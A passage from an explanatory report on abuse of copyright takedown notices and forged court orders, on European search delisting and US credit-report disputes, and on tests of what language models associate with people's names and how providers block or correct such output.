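3. The sender tells a search engine or hosting company that the copy is the original work and that the genuine article infringes it.
4. An employee who compares the two pages sees identical text with the older date on the copy, so the complaint looks sound and the company removes the genuine article.
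5. The sender deletes the copy, which leaves the text on neither page.

The date on a web page proves little, because the site's owner can type in any date. Domain registration records sometimes show that the date is false. *Dark Ops Undercovered*, by Qurium, a Swedish group that hosts independent media, describes a notice against a Chilean radio station's article about doctors involved in torture under Pinochet. The supposed original was dated August 2013, but the sender had registered the site's domain name only in April 2019. This check fails if the copy is on an established blogging service, because the service's domain name is older than the article. After Investigate Europe linked the gambling firm Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites, unknown people put back-dated copies of critical reports on Tumblr.

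Peigné (2025) reports in *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé* that Google received more than 50 copyright notices about Investigate Europe's Soft2bet story. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its media partners, or others quoting the findings, of copying. Google removed articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia from its search results. The partners got them restored through counter-notices, but new false complaints soon followed. Soft2bet did not answer questions about whether it knew of the complaints.

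Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the Lumen archive, looked for this method on a larger scale. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that she found nearly 34,000 suspect notices from 30 senders. The notices targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites, and generally concerned allegations of corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct against the same set of people. Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet* reports that later posts raised the total to more than 89,000. Tewari also read 500 randomly chosen notices that relied on one fake news site, and all of them concerned allegations of crime.

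Masson, writing for a Canadian law school's blog, reports that 99.2% of the notices in the first group failed, with about 300 successful removals between June 2019 and January 2022. But the senders averaged about 60 notices for each domain, and they needed only one success to hide an article. If each notice had an independent 0.8% chance of success, 100 notices against one article would have about a 55% chance of removing it. Google probably treats repeated notices alike, so the real figure may be lower. Still, because filing is free, a sender has little reason to stop after the first refusal.

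### Reputation firms

The notice against Sánchez was part of a commercial service. Leaked documents show that the surveillance company's parent had hired Eliminalia, a Spanish firm that promised to erase its clients' pasts. The parent company's founder paid more than €12,000 to have 13 articles and three search terms removed. The marketing expert named on the notice denied sending it and said someone had used his name without permission.

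Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit, obtained nearly 50,000 of Eliminalia's documents and shared them with other news organisations. OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023) counts over 1,400 clients, including hundreds who had been accused or convicted of crimes. Some clients were ordinary people trying to remove malicious material. The founder wrote that he started the firm after working out how to remove online accounts of the abuse he had suffered as a child. Eliminalia's lawyers accused the reporters of bias and declined to answer their questions. An Italian client told OCCRP that it had hired the firm to remove content only by legal means.

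Qurium searched Lumen for the names of Eliminalia's websites and traced 92 false copyright complaints to them. It found that 72% of the targeted articles were still online. Complaints about those articles may have succeeded anyway, because they went to Google, which can remove a page from its search results while the page stays online.

When removal failed, the firm used other methods. It ran about 600 imitation news sites, some of which published flattering stories about its clients to push critical articles down the search results. In 2019, an employee told a client that the firm would publish articles about an imaginary professional with the client's name. Such articles could also mislead an AI provider that checks complaints by searching the web. A client with a real conviction could claim that a chatbot had confused him with someone else, as one did with Jeffery Battle, and the reviewer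 would find a second person who seemed to fit.

### Forged and fraudulent court orders

A provider might decide to act only when a court has found a statement false. Google has often removed pages from its results because of such court orders, even when the order was against the author and did not bind Google. In 2016 it removed a newspaper article after receiving a Florida judgment that called the article defamatory. The case number belonged to a different lawsuit, and nobody had sued the reporter.

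Volokh, in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, summarises what he found among orders that Google had received and passed to Lumen, mostly between 2012 and October 2016. About 700 looked legitimate. The others fell into these groups:

| Problem with the order | Number found |
|---|---|
| Apparent forgery | Over 90 |
| Real order, but the defendant may not exist | Over 30 |
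| Real defendant who apparently lied about writing the post | Probably over 30 |
| Order used against official documents or news articles that the defendant did not write | About 10 |
| No real attempt to find the defendant | About 60 |

Google can detect most forged orders by looking up the case, and Volokh thinks it usually does. It has much more trouble detecting a genuine order obtained by deceiving the judge. In the fake-defendant cases, the court received a complaint from the plaintiff and a confession in the name of someone who did not exist. Since neither side disputed anything, the judge had no reason to look further.

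The suspect orders make up about 24% of the total, but this is not a fraud rate, because Volokh calls the evidence less clear for several of the groups and some of the forgeries date from after October 2016. He also warns that some of the 700 may involve fraud too subtle for him to detect. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, Volokh (2021) says the scale and brazenness of the schemes surprised him. Someone later sent Google a copyright notice against that article, and Google refused it.

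### Notices that hardly bothered to deceive

On 25 March 2026, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that a British company, Clickout Media, was buying news websites and using their search rankings to promote online casinos. Google removed the story from its results within five days. The sender of the notice accused Press Gazette of copying "our entire content word for word", but the supposed original was a 2024 article in The Verge, which had not complained. Nobody had made a back-dated copy of the story to support the claim. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, adds that Google also removed a follow-up by another publication, Search Engine Land, after a similar complaint.

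Google restored the Press Gazette story by 31 March. In June it removed a second one, about error-strewn articles by AI-generated reporters on sites that Clickout Media had bought. The second notice came from an entity called DRF Corp and cited a deleted Reddit post about casinos (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*). Google had restored that story by 2 July. Nobody has established who was behind either notice, and Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* does not go as far as blaming Clickout Media. Techdirt considers Google better than most companies at rejecting bad notices, but says the first story was missing when public interest was probably highest.

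Notice-and-blocking relies on an employee running a search when someone complains about an AI answer. If a false copyright notice has hidden the only article about a real prosecution from Google, the employee may find nothing and block the true allegation as a hallucination. The block could remain in place after Google restores the article.

The largest documented campaign targeted T-shirt sellers rather than information about people. Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that two men believed to live in Vietnam had used at least 65 accounts to report more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to competing shops. They claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, among others, and sometimes entered "TESTTT" as the company name. One retailer lost more than $5 million in sales over the 2022 holiday season before Google restored its pages. Hiding a single news story would take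 far fewer notices.

### Why the law rarely deters false notices

Section 512(f), which penalizes knowingly false notices, had its best-known success in 2004 against Diebold, a voting-machine maker that had used copyright notices against people who published its leaked emails. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the court ruled that "no reasonable copyright holder" could have thought copyright protected parts of the email archive. EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages* reports that Diebold then agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees. This was a settlement, though people often call it a court award.

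The court in that case applied the standard of what a reasonable sender would have believed. Later the same year, a federal appeals court applied a different standard in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*. The film industry group had complained about a website that advertised full-length films, but had not tried to download one. The court held that an honest belief was enough, even if it was unreasonable.

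The same court, the Ninth Circuit, kept this test in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. It required copyright owners to consider fair use before sending a notice, and accepted that a sender could be liable for wilful blindness, meaning deliberate avoidance of the truth. But Stephanie Lenz could not use that argument, because she had not shown that Universal believed there was a high probability of fair use. She could seek nominal damages, which would do little to cover legal fees. In 2016 the court amended its opinion. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) explains that the court kept the duty to consider fair use but deleted a statement that failing to do so would raise a question for trial about the sender's good faith.

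*Rossi* and *Lenz* protect a record company that misjudges a parody, but not someone who forges a date, since that person knows the notice is false. Section 512(f) can work when the sender is identifiable. Internet Cases' *Game developer prevails in action over bogus DMCA takedown notices* describes a 2024 judgment for the game company Bungie against a sender who had no authority to act for it.

The greater obstacle in fraud cases is finding the sender and collecting any money. Google told Investigate Europe that it generally reveals the people behind false notices only to law enforcement, so a small publisher may not know whom to sue. In the T-shirt case, *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the defendants never appeared, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California banned them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. Google had claimed damages in its complaint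 but asked only for a ban when it sought the default judgment. In *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, TorrentFreak doubted that the ban would affect other scammers much. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, did seek money from flagrant abusers, but its *DMCA Section 512 Study* (2017) reports that it could neither recover its costs nor collect on the judgments it won.

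Prosecution for perjury should be a more serious threat, because people who send notices based on back-dated copies falsely swear that they own the copyright or act for its owner. However, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the media researcher Courtney Radsch knew of no prosecution over notices targeting journalists. Prosecutors have pursued cases over forged court orders, including one described by The Volokh Conspiracy that ended in a guilty plea.

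### What made the fraud cheap, and what exposed it

Google's copyright form requires filers to give a name and email address and tick some boxes, but not to prove their identity. Filing is free, and freelancers advertise takedowns for as little as €20 each. Google may not tell the publisher about a removal, and Press Gazette learned of both removals from search specialists following the story. An article can disappear within days, while its publisher may need weeks to notice and object. Press Gazette got its first story back about a day after contacting Google. However, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* points out that most sites can't attract that kind of attention.

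Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation expects a similar procedure for defamation to invite the same abuse. In Techdirt's *Copyright Abuses Preview A World Without Section 230*, he argues that platforms have no stake in individual posts and that falsity is harder to judge than copying. The record of copyright fraud does not show that every complaints system must fail in the same way, because a different procedure could charge a fee, check identities or notify publishers. But none of those changes would help a reviewer decide whether an accusation is true.

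These cases show that people have used false notices to hide accurate reporting, and that some have paid a lot to do so, but not how often this happens or succeeds. Researchers most easily find careless fraud, such as thousands of notices citing the same fake website. If a sender uses a new blog each time and the publisher never notices the removal, the case goes uncounted. Lumen has no information about a notice beyond what the notice contains, so its archive usually can't show whether the company removed the page.

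Without Lumen, outsiders would have seen very little of this fraud. Google's results page linked to the notices against Press Gazette, and Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* credits the archive with making Volokh's research possible. Lumen covers only companies that choose to share notices, and Radsch says that Meta does not. Lumen also limits access. Hacking, But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* describes how Lumen refused a researcher the bulk access she wanted for a study of one prolific sender.

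An archive of complaints about AI answers would be harder to publish safely than an archive of copyright notices. Copyright notices can usually appear almost in full, and researchers detect campaigns of false notices by matching senders and web addresses. But Lumen removes complainants' names from defamation complaints. If an archive printed Brian Hood's complaint with his name, it would repeat the false bribery accusation to anyone who searched for him. Without the names, researchers could not easily tell whether one person had sent a hundred complaints or whether the reported answers were true.

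## Records of delisting requests and credit-report disputes

Many people who misused copyright forms wanted control over what others could find out about them. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to seek that control directly by asking a search engine to drop a page from the results for their name. These requests often concern true information that someone wants hidden. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people dispute information about their debts in a credit report that they say is false.

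### The Google Spain test

In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but told Google to stop showing them in results for his name. The EU's Court of Justice backed that approach in its May 2014 *Google Spain* ruling.

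According to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a person can have a page delisted if its information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, given the time that has passed, and if their privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding it. Even a true and lawful article can be delisted under this test. The court expected privacy to outweigh that interest in most cases, but not where the person's role in public life gave people a good reason to look.

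Delisting affects only searches for the person's name. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, which would disappear from the results for "john smith" but not from those for "trip to paris". Google applies the removal to its European sites, and to all its sites for users in the requester's country.

A requester sends Google an identity document, the web addresses, the searches that lead to them and a short explanation. According to Bertram and colleagues, reviewers then consider whether the request is valid, who is asking, what the page is about and who published it. Reviewers refused to delist an article about a senior company figure's long prison sentence for attempted fraud, because the crime was serious and relevant to his profession. They delisted three Spanish government pages summoning someone to city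 hall over a tax debt, a case much like Costeja González's.

In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court of Justice added a rule about proof for requests based on falsity. The requester must supply whatever evidence can reasonably be expected to show that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate, but does not need a court ruling first. Google does not have to investigate or contact the publisher. If the evidence leaves the matter in doubt, Google can keep the page in its results.

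### What people ask Google to hide

Bertram and colleagues analysed all the requests Google decided between May 2014 and May 2019. About 503,000 requesters asked it to delist 3.2 million web addresses, and it agreed to delist 44.5% of them. From 2016, reviewers also recorded what each page contained. The table leaves out requests with basic errors, such as an incomplete address.

| Content of the page | Share of requested addresses | Share delisted |
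|---|---|---|
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Requester's name not on the page | 20.0% | 100% |
| Written by the requester | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Crime | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Address, contact details or pictures | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Political activity | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, sexual orientation and other sensitive details | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Other | 16.3% | 70.4% |

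More than a third of the delistings in the table involved pages that did not name the requester, so Google had no competing public interest to weigh. Requests about home addresses were nearly as easy to decide. The difficult requests concerned crime, professional wrongdoing and politics, and Google delisted about 82,000 such pages in less than three and a half years. Some of these delistings were plainly reasonable, such as that of an article about a man's acquittal of domestic violence. But these pages were also the most likely to contain true information that the public needed.

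Private individuals asked Google to delist 84% of the web addresses, and Google granted 46.5% of their requests. It granted 77% of requests from minors, 13% from politicians and officials, and none from companies. The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation-management firms, accounted for 16.3% of the addresses requested and 23.4% of those delisted. These shares imply a success rate of about 64% for them and 41% for everyone else. The firms may have known which requests would succeed, so the difference is not evidence of fraud.

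Some requesters tried to deceive the reviewers. A man with two convictions for domestic violence asked Google to delist pages, arguing that his first conviction was "spent", meaning local law treated it as too old to count against him. He said all the pages were about that conviction and did not mention that the second was still current. The reviewers noticed and refused the request.

A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents stating that he had been acquitted, and Google delisted 150 URLs. He later asked it to delist pages about another conviction, this time for manufacturing court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers rechecked the documents he had sent, found that they were forged and restored all 150 URLs. If he had not made the later request, the pages might have stayed delisted.

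Ordinary mistakes were much more common than fraud. From 2016, Google rejected 25.8% of requests because of errors such as giving facebook.com instead of a profile's address. In the first two months, the median decision took 85 days because reviewers were still working out how to apply the court's ruling. After January 2017, the median was six days.

### Requests since 2019

By mid-February 2025, people had asked Google to delist about 6.8 million web addresses, and Google had delisted 51.3% of those it had decided on, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Subtracting the totals in the 2019 study gives a rate of nearly 60% for decisions after May 2019, but this is only an estimate because Google has revised its older figures. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* describes one correction that removed 65,063 addresses from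 the total. A change of that size would barely affect the estimate.

Much of the increase could come from a change in which pages people asked Google to delist. In the 2019 study, Facebook was the subject of the most requests, and no Swedish people-search site was among the top 20. By 2025, Google had delisted more URLs from one such site, MrKoll, than from any other site, and had granted about three-quarters of the requests against it. Pages listing home addresses are easy to get delisted, so a higher success rate does not mean that Google had become more willing to hide news.

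People asked Google to delist about 814,000 web addresses in 2024, 37% more than in 2023. Polskie Radio, citing the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, reports that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025. By comparison, copyright owners now report about 814,000 addresses to Google in roughly an hour and a half. The much lower volume of delisting requests makes individual review far more practical.

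Google seems to be using less human review, however. Bertram and colleagues wrote that the decisions involved no automation. Google's FAQs now describe an automated first stage, which can settle straightforward requests without a reviewer. In October 2026 a Milan court ordered Google to change its delisting procedure by 15 November. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court objected to overly standardised, automated replies.

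The president of the association behind the case said requesters would now be able to submit documents and understand why Google had refused their requests, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026). Google said it would appeal and that dedicated teams examined each case carefully.

### Who can object to a delisting

If Google refuses a delisting request, the requester can take the case to a data protection authority or a court. Publishers have much less recourse. Google tells them about a delisting where it can, and they can ask it to reconsider, but it does not tell them who made the request. An editor whose article names ten people may therefore have to guess which one objected and why.

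This secrecy is meant to stop site owners from moving the text to a new address, where the delisting no longer applies. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google, partly for telling site owners which pages it had delisted and who had asked. But the secrecy also means that removals, unlike refusals, rarely get an outside check. Readers are in an even weaker position than publishers, because someone who searches for a businessman and finds nothing about his conviction has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

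Independent researchers cannot check the removals either. Bertram and colleagues, who all worked for Google, say that they could not publish the web addresses or the reasons for individual decisions without exposing the requesters. They describe an earlier study by Xue and colleagues of 283 delisted addresses that news organisations had made public, of which 221 concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism or other crimes. Because news organisations had chosen what to disclose, that share is weak evidence about delisting as a whole, but the sample does show that Google has hidden pages about serious crimes from name searches.

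Outside Europe, a requester may have no regulator that can overrule Google. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in August 2025 that Google had broken the law by continuing to show certain articles about a person. The commissioner cannot issue binding orders and so asked a court for one a year later, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court in connection with search engine* (2026).

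### How a credit-report dispute works

A credit report lists a person's loans, payment history and unpaid debts. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile most US reports from data that lenders and debt collectors send them, and sell them to other lenders. Like the subject of an AI answer, the person described is usually not the customer. When someone finds a mistake, the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets out the following steps:

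1. The person tells the credit bureau which entry is wrong and why. Disputing is free and does not require proof, although the bureau can reject a frivolous dispute if it explains its reasons.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the source of the entry, such as a bank, and passes on all the relevant information it has received.
3. The source investigates and replies. The bureau has 30 days to finish this *reinvestigation*, or up to 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime.
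4. The bureau must correct or delete any entry that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
5. If the bureau keeps the entry, the person can add a *statement of dispute*. The bureau may limit it to 100 words if it offers help with writing it, and must include it, or a fair summary, in later reports.

A bank that does not answer in time loses the dispute, much as a Content ID claimant does on YouTube. The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the source certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the person within five business days. The Act also sets fixed time limits for much of what Google has to weigh case by case. Most negative entries must come off a report after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, even if no one asks.

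### How often disputes succeed

The best evidence on credit-report accuracy comes from a study that Congress required the FTC to carry out, published in the agency's 2012 report to Congress. Researchers helped 1,001 randomly selected people review nearly 3,000 of their credit reports and dispute any errors that might matter to a lender. About 26% of participants found at least one such error, and 21% had a report changed after a dispute.

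Four out of five people who filed disputes got at least some change to their credit reports, but for most the effect was small. About 13% of all participants saw their credit score change, and about 5% saw it change by more than 25 points, which could affect the price of a loan.

The study counted an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report. This measure is imperfect because a bureau might delete a true entry when the bank failed to reply, or keep a false one when the bank repeated its mistake. The participants also had expert help, so the success rate for people who dispute errors alone is probably lower than four out of five.

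In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right, so some of the bureaus' refusals were correct even according to the people who filed the disputes. The other 84 still thought that at least some of the information was wrong, but 42 of them planned to give up anyway. The number of people who give up is therefore a poor measure of how many refusals were correct.

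Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, suggest much more dissatisfaction. The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, and around 85% concerned credit or consumer reporting. The total cannot be turned into an error rate because the complaints do not come from a random sample, one person can file several, and credit-repair firms, which charge people to clean up their reports, encourage complaints in bulk.

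In a January 2022 report, the CFPB found that the three bureaus had reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The CFPB criticised the bureaus for failing to answer complaints properly when they suspected a third party was involved. Mass-produced complaints were a real problem, but the bureaus' approach also penalised people who had honestly asked someone for help.

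### Why bad entries survive

Suppose a woman's credit report shows a missed payment on a card she had already cancelled, and she sends the bureau a two-page explanation and a letter from the bank confirming the cancellation date. For many years, the bureau would have reduced this to a short numerical code meaning roughly "disputes the account's status", perhaps with a line of comment, and sent it to the bank electronically. A 2012 CFPB study of the three bureaus found that they passed about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the information, generally without the documents people had mailed in. The bureaus upgraded the system in 2013 so that it could carry attachments.

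The bank then compares the bureau's entry with its own records. This catches copying errors, but if the mistake began in the bank's records, the two match and the bank reports the missed payment as verified. A US appeals court criticised this kind of check in *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), which concerned a woman whose report listed accounts that someone else had fraudulently opened in her name. The court held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what creditors tell it, depending on what it knows about their reliability and how much a further check would cost.

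An AI provider that checks a disputed answer against the web page it came from would repeat the bank's mistake if the page was false, as the Hagrid article was.

An error that a bureau has deleted can also return, because lenders typically send new data every month and may include the error again if they haven't fixed their own records. The FTC's follow-up found very few such cases, but even a rare fault would affect many people at Equifax, which was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered the company to pay $15 million for failures that included ignoring people's documents and letting deleted errors back into reports.

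### A note instead of a decision

A statement of dispute is hard to use to hide the truth, because the disputed entry stays in place. If a surgeon added one to a disciplinary record, patients could still read the record.

A dispute statement does little good in credit reporting, because lenders rely heavily on scores and scoring software generally doesn't factor in its content. A person reading an AI answer would see the note. But a note can repeat an accusation that nobody would otherwise have made. Brian Hood would gain little from an answer that called him guilty of bribery and added that he disagreed. The remedy suits disputes over a real source better than disputes over claims the AI invented.

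*TU and RE v Google* sets a similar rule for search. If Google knows that someone has begun proceedings over a page's accuracy, it must warn users that the information is in dispute. This gives the person some protection while a court decides, but only if they can afford to start a case or can persuade a regulator to take it up.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful removals

The two systems put the burden of uncertainty on opposite sides.

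| | Delisting in Europe | US credit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Google | The credit bureau, mostly on the source's word |
| What the person must provide | Identity, addresses and reasons; evidence if they allege falsity | Identity and an explanation of the error |
| Whether anyone consults the source | Google need not contact the publisher | The bureau must contact the lender or collector |
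| What happens if the truth stays unclear | Google may keep the result | The bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify |
| Options after a refusal | Data protection authority or court | Statement of dispute, complaint to a regulator or lawsuit |

As written, the credit rule favours removal, but a source can prevent it by replying that its records match. Wrongful refusal is therefore the more likely mistake when a bank answers the dispute. Wrongful removal becomes more likely when the source has lost its records, gone out of business or decided that a small debt isn't worth the work. Nobody has measured how often each mistake occurs, because that would require independently checking what each person owed.

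Google has refused nearly half of delisting requests, although the incentives described earlier should lead it to agree to almost all of them. It may have more reason to refuse than a web host does, because complete search results are valuable, and the low volume of requests has allowed staff to read the pages. A company can evidently turn down many requests under a rule that favours removal, though some of Google's refusals were clerical and others may have been wrong. Wrongful removals are the mistakes most likely to last, because the people who lose the information don't know to appeal.

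### Entries that can be looked up

When Google delists a page, it changes what its index returns for a name. A credit bureau can open a person's file and confirm that a missed payment is no longer listed. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) points out that a language model has no separate entry to remove. The success rates of delisting requests and credit-report disputes are therefore not evidence that a provider could make a model stop repeating a claim.

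Search engines and chatbots also differ in how much a remedy would hide. Delisting removes a page from the results of searches for a person's name, but people can still find the page by searching for the event. A chatbot might supply the name when asked about the event, for example "who was convicted of defrauding the hospital?" A filter that acted only on questions containing the name would miss this answer, while one that blocked the name in every answer would hide more than a delisting does.

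Both systems also have a source outside the company, such as a newspaper page or a bank's records, while a statement fabricated by a model may have no source. Under the credit rule, a provider would have to remove any statement it could not verify, which would quickly get rid of most fabrications. But people could also use the rule to remove true statements whose only evidence was in a paper court file or behind a newspaper's paywall.

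## Tests of what models say about people and of ways to change it

When a provider accepts a complaint, it has to change what its model produces and then check that the change worked. Asking the question again is a weak check, because a false statement may appear in only a few per cent of answers. Researchers have found more sensitive measures that use the probabilities behind the answers. They have also tested several repairs, from blocking a name to retraining part of the model.

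### Ranking a true fact against false ones

Staufer built a test called WikiMem to find out which facts about a person a model has learned. To check whether a model connects Simone de Beauvoir with Paris, the test runs as follows:

1. The software takes her birthplace from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and states it in 11 differently worded sentences.
2. It makes copies of each sentence that replace Paris with other places, drawn from a list of 100.
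3. It measures how improbable each sentence is according to the model. The measure, *negative log-likelihood*, adds up −log *p* over the sentence, where *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it.
4. It repeats the measurement with scrambled versions of her name, because a French-looking name might make Paris more likely by itself.
5. It ranks the places by how much the real name improves the sentence's probability. If Paris comes first, the model passes for that wording.

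The full formula also compares the named person with an unspecified "this person". With the weighting Staufer chose, that term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. Writing *N* for the negative log-likelihood, what remains is

score = average *N* with scrambled names − *N* with the real name.

Suppose the Paris sentence has an *N* of 26 with scrambled names and 20 with the real one, so its score is 6. If the values for the Lyon sentence are 25 and 24, Lyon's score is 1, and Paris ranks higher.

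Staufer ran the test on 200 people, half of them well known, using 15 freely available models, and gives detailed results for nine. On a strict count, which requires the true value to come first in all 11 wordings, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had learned 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. On a lenient count, which requires only one successful wording, the figure for well-known people rises above 80%. The strict count is a better guide to how reliably a fact comes up. The lenient count better shows whether a persistent user could extract it, and Staufer suggests this may be enough under the GDPR, where the test is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably likely means.

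Larger models had not always learned more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 18.7% on the lesser-known people, lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had learned nothing about 46 of them, perhaps because the company had filtered its training data.

Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so these rates are weak evidence about people with hardly any online presence. The test also covers only facts that the tester already knows. A provider investigating a complaint could instead put the disputed allegation among the candidates. If the model ranked "embezzlement" above a hundred other accusations for the radio host Walters in most wordings, the error would be a stable part of the weights. Otherwise, the answer might have come from chance or from the user's prompt.

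### What GPT-4o guessed about ordinary people

Companies that sell access to a model rarely let outsiders measure the probability the model assigns to a sentence of their own. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, worked around this by cutting the last word of a sentence to two letters, as in "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asking the model to complete it. Their tool tries the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random pairs of letters, in five wordings, and looks for completions that keep recurring.

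In the study, 303 EU residents used the tool to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. (Another 155 people answered a survey without using the tool, for a total of 458 participants.) Each user chose three of 50 features and judged the model's guesses. The top guess was right 45% of the time, and for 11 features it was right at least 60% of the time. But very few users tested two of those 11 features. Three tested awards they had received, and eight tested the number of people they had killed, for which the right answer was presumably zero.

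The table shows some of the features, with the share of users who said they had seen the information online or put it there.

| Feature | Top guess correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Citizenship | 62% | 62% |
| Place of birth | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 29% | 58% |
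| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |

GPT-4o got only two out of 30 occupations right, although occupations were nearly always online and should have been easy if it was recalling these people from its training data. It did best on features that have few possible values or can be inferred from a name. Its guesses were correct 50.3% of the time for users who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the rest. It made slightly fewer correct guesses about people with rare names than about people with common ones, although a rare name should make it easier for a model to recall an individual.

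Memory may still have played some part. Guesses were right 60.8% of the time when the information was online and 32.2% when it was not. But about a quarter of the correct guesses were about sex or gender, which was usually online as well, and this could explain much of the gap. Staufer and Morehouse also point out that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, so GPT-4o was not just guessing the most common value. The two-letter hint may also explain this, since few eye colours begin with "bl". The tool subtracts what the model would say about an unnamed person, which should cancel some of the hint's effect, but the results are a poor guide to what GPT-4o would answer if asked directly.

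Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, accept that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model remembered a fact or inferred it. They add that several people may share a name and that a person can have several true employers or addresses, some out of date. Adding a detail such as "from Stuttgart" helps pick out the right person but may steer the model towards a stereotype.

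Users considered only 4% of the guesses a privacy violation, yet 72% wanted companies to erase or correct the personal data their models generate. Some said the data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or errors. The survey covered erasing and correcting in one question, so it can't show how many people wanted each. Users also rarely tested the information that people in the survey had worried about most. Fewer than 3% tested their phone number, and a similar share tested a medical condition.

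Staufer and Morehouse recommend that data protection rights cover consistent statements about a person, whether true or false, but not inconsistent guesses. Providers would then not have to correct random output. But this would also exclude some of the worst cases. An invented crime that appears in one answer in twenty is inconsistent, yet someone may lose a job because a single reader saw it.

### Guesses about people who do not exist

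The same project tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Staufer and Morehouse found that the larger models were often right about famous people's religion, party membership and sexual orientation, with precision frequently above 80%. Confidence, meaning how strongly the answers converged on one value, was generally lower for the invented names.

Confidence did not fall to zero for people who did not exist, though. Several models kept returning the same default, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number, and so scored high confidence on wrong answers. Only Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, had almost no confidence about nonexistent people, and it was also among the least accurate on real people. A provider therefore cannot assume that a consistent answer about an obscure person reflects anything the model has learned about them.

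Chatbots that search the web can be much more accurate about private people. In December 2025, Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten of them and outdated ones for seven more. GPT-4o guessed only 29% of residences correctly even with a two-letter hint, though a tester would usually have accepted the right town. Addresses are widely available on people-search sites, so Grok could have given them without storing them in its weights, and changing those weights might not have changed its answers.

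### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its answers broke off with an error message however users worded the request. They found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again. ChatGPT had given well-publicised false answers about both Hood and Turley, so OpenAI had probably blocked their names deliberately.

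An output filter on names stops any answer that contains a listed name, and a provider can add a name in minutes. But filtering "David Mayer" blocks answers about everyone with that name, not just the person who complained. Outsiders can also misuse the filter by putting a listed name on a web page, which a chatbot may then be unable to summarise.

Volokh's proposed table of forbidden assertions would be narrower, since it blocks an answer only when both a name and an allegation match. It would have let ChatGPT call Hood a whistleblower. The case of the two Jeffrey Battles would remain unsolved, because the false answer about the aerospace expert and a true answer about the convicted terrorist contain the same name and the same crime. A filter has to use surrounding details, such as an employer or a date, to tell them apart.

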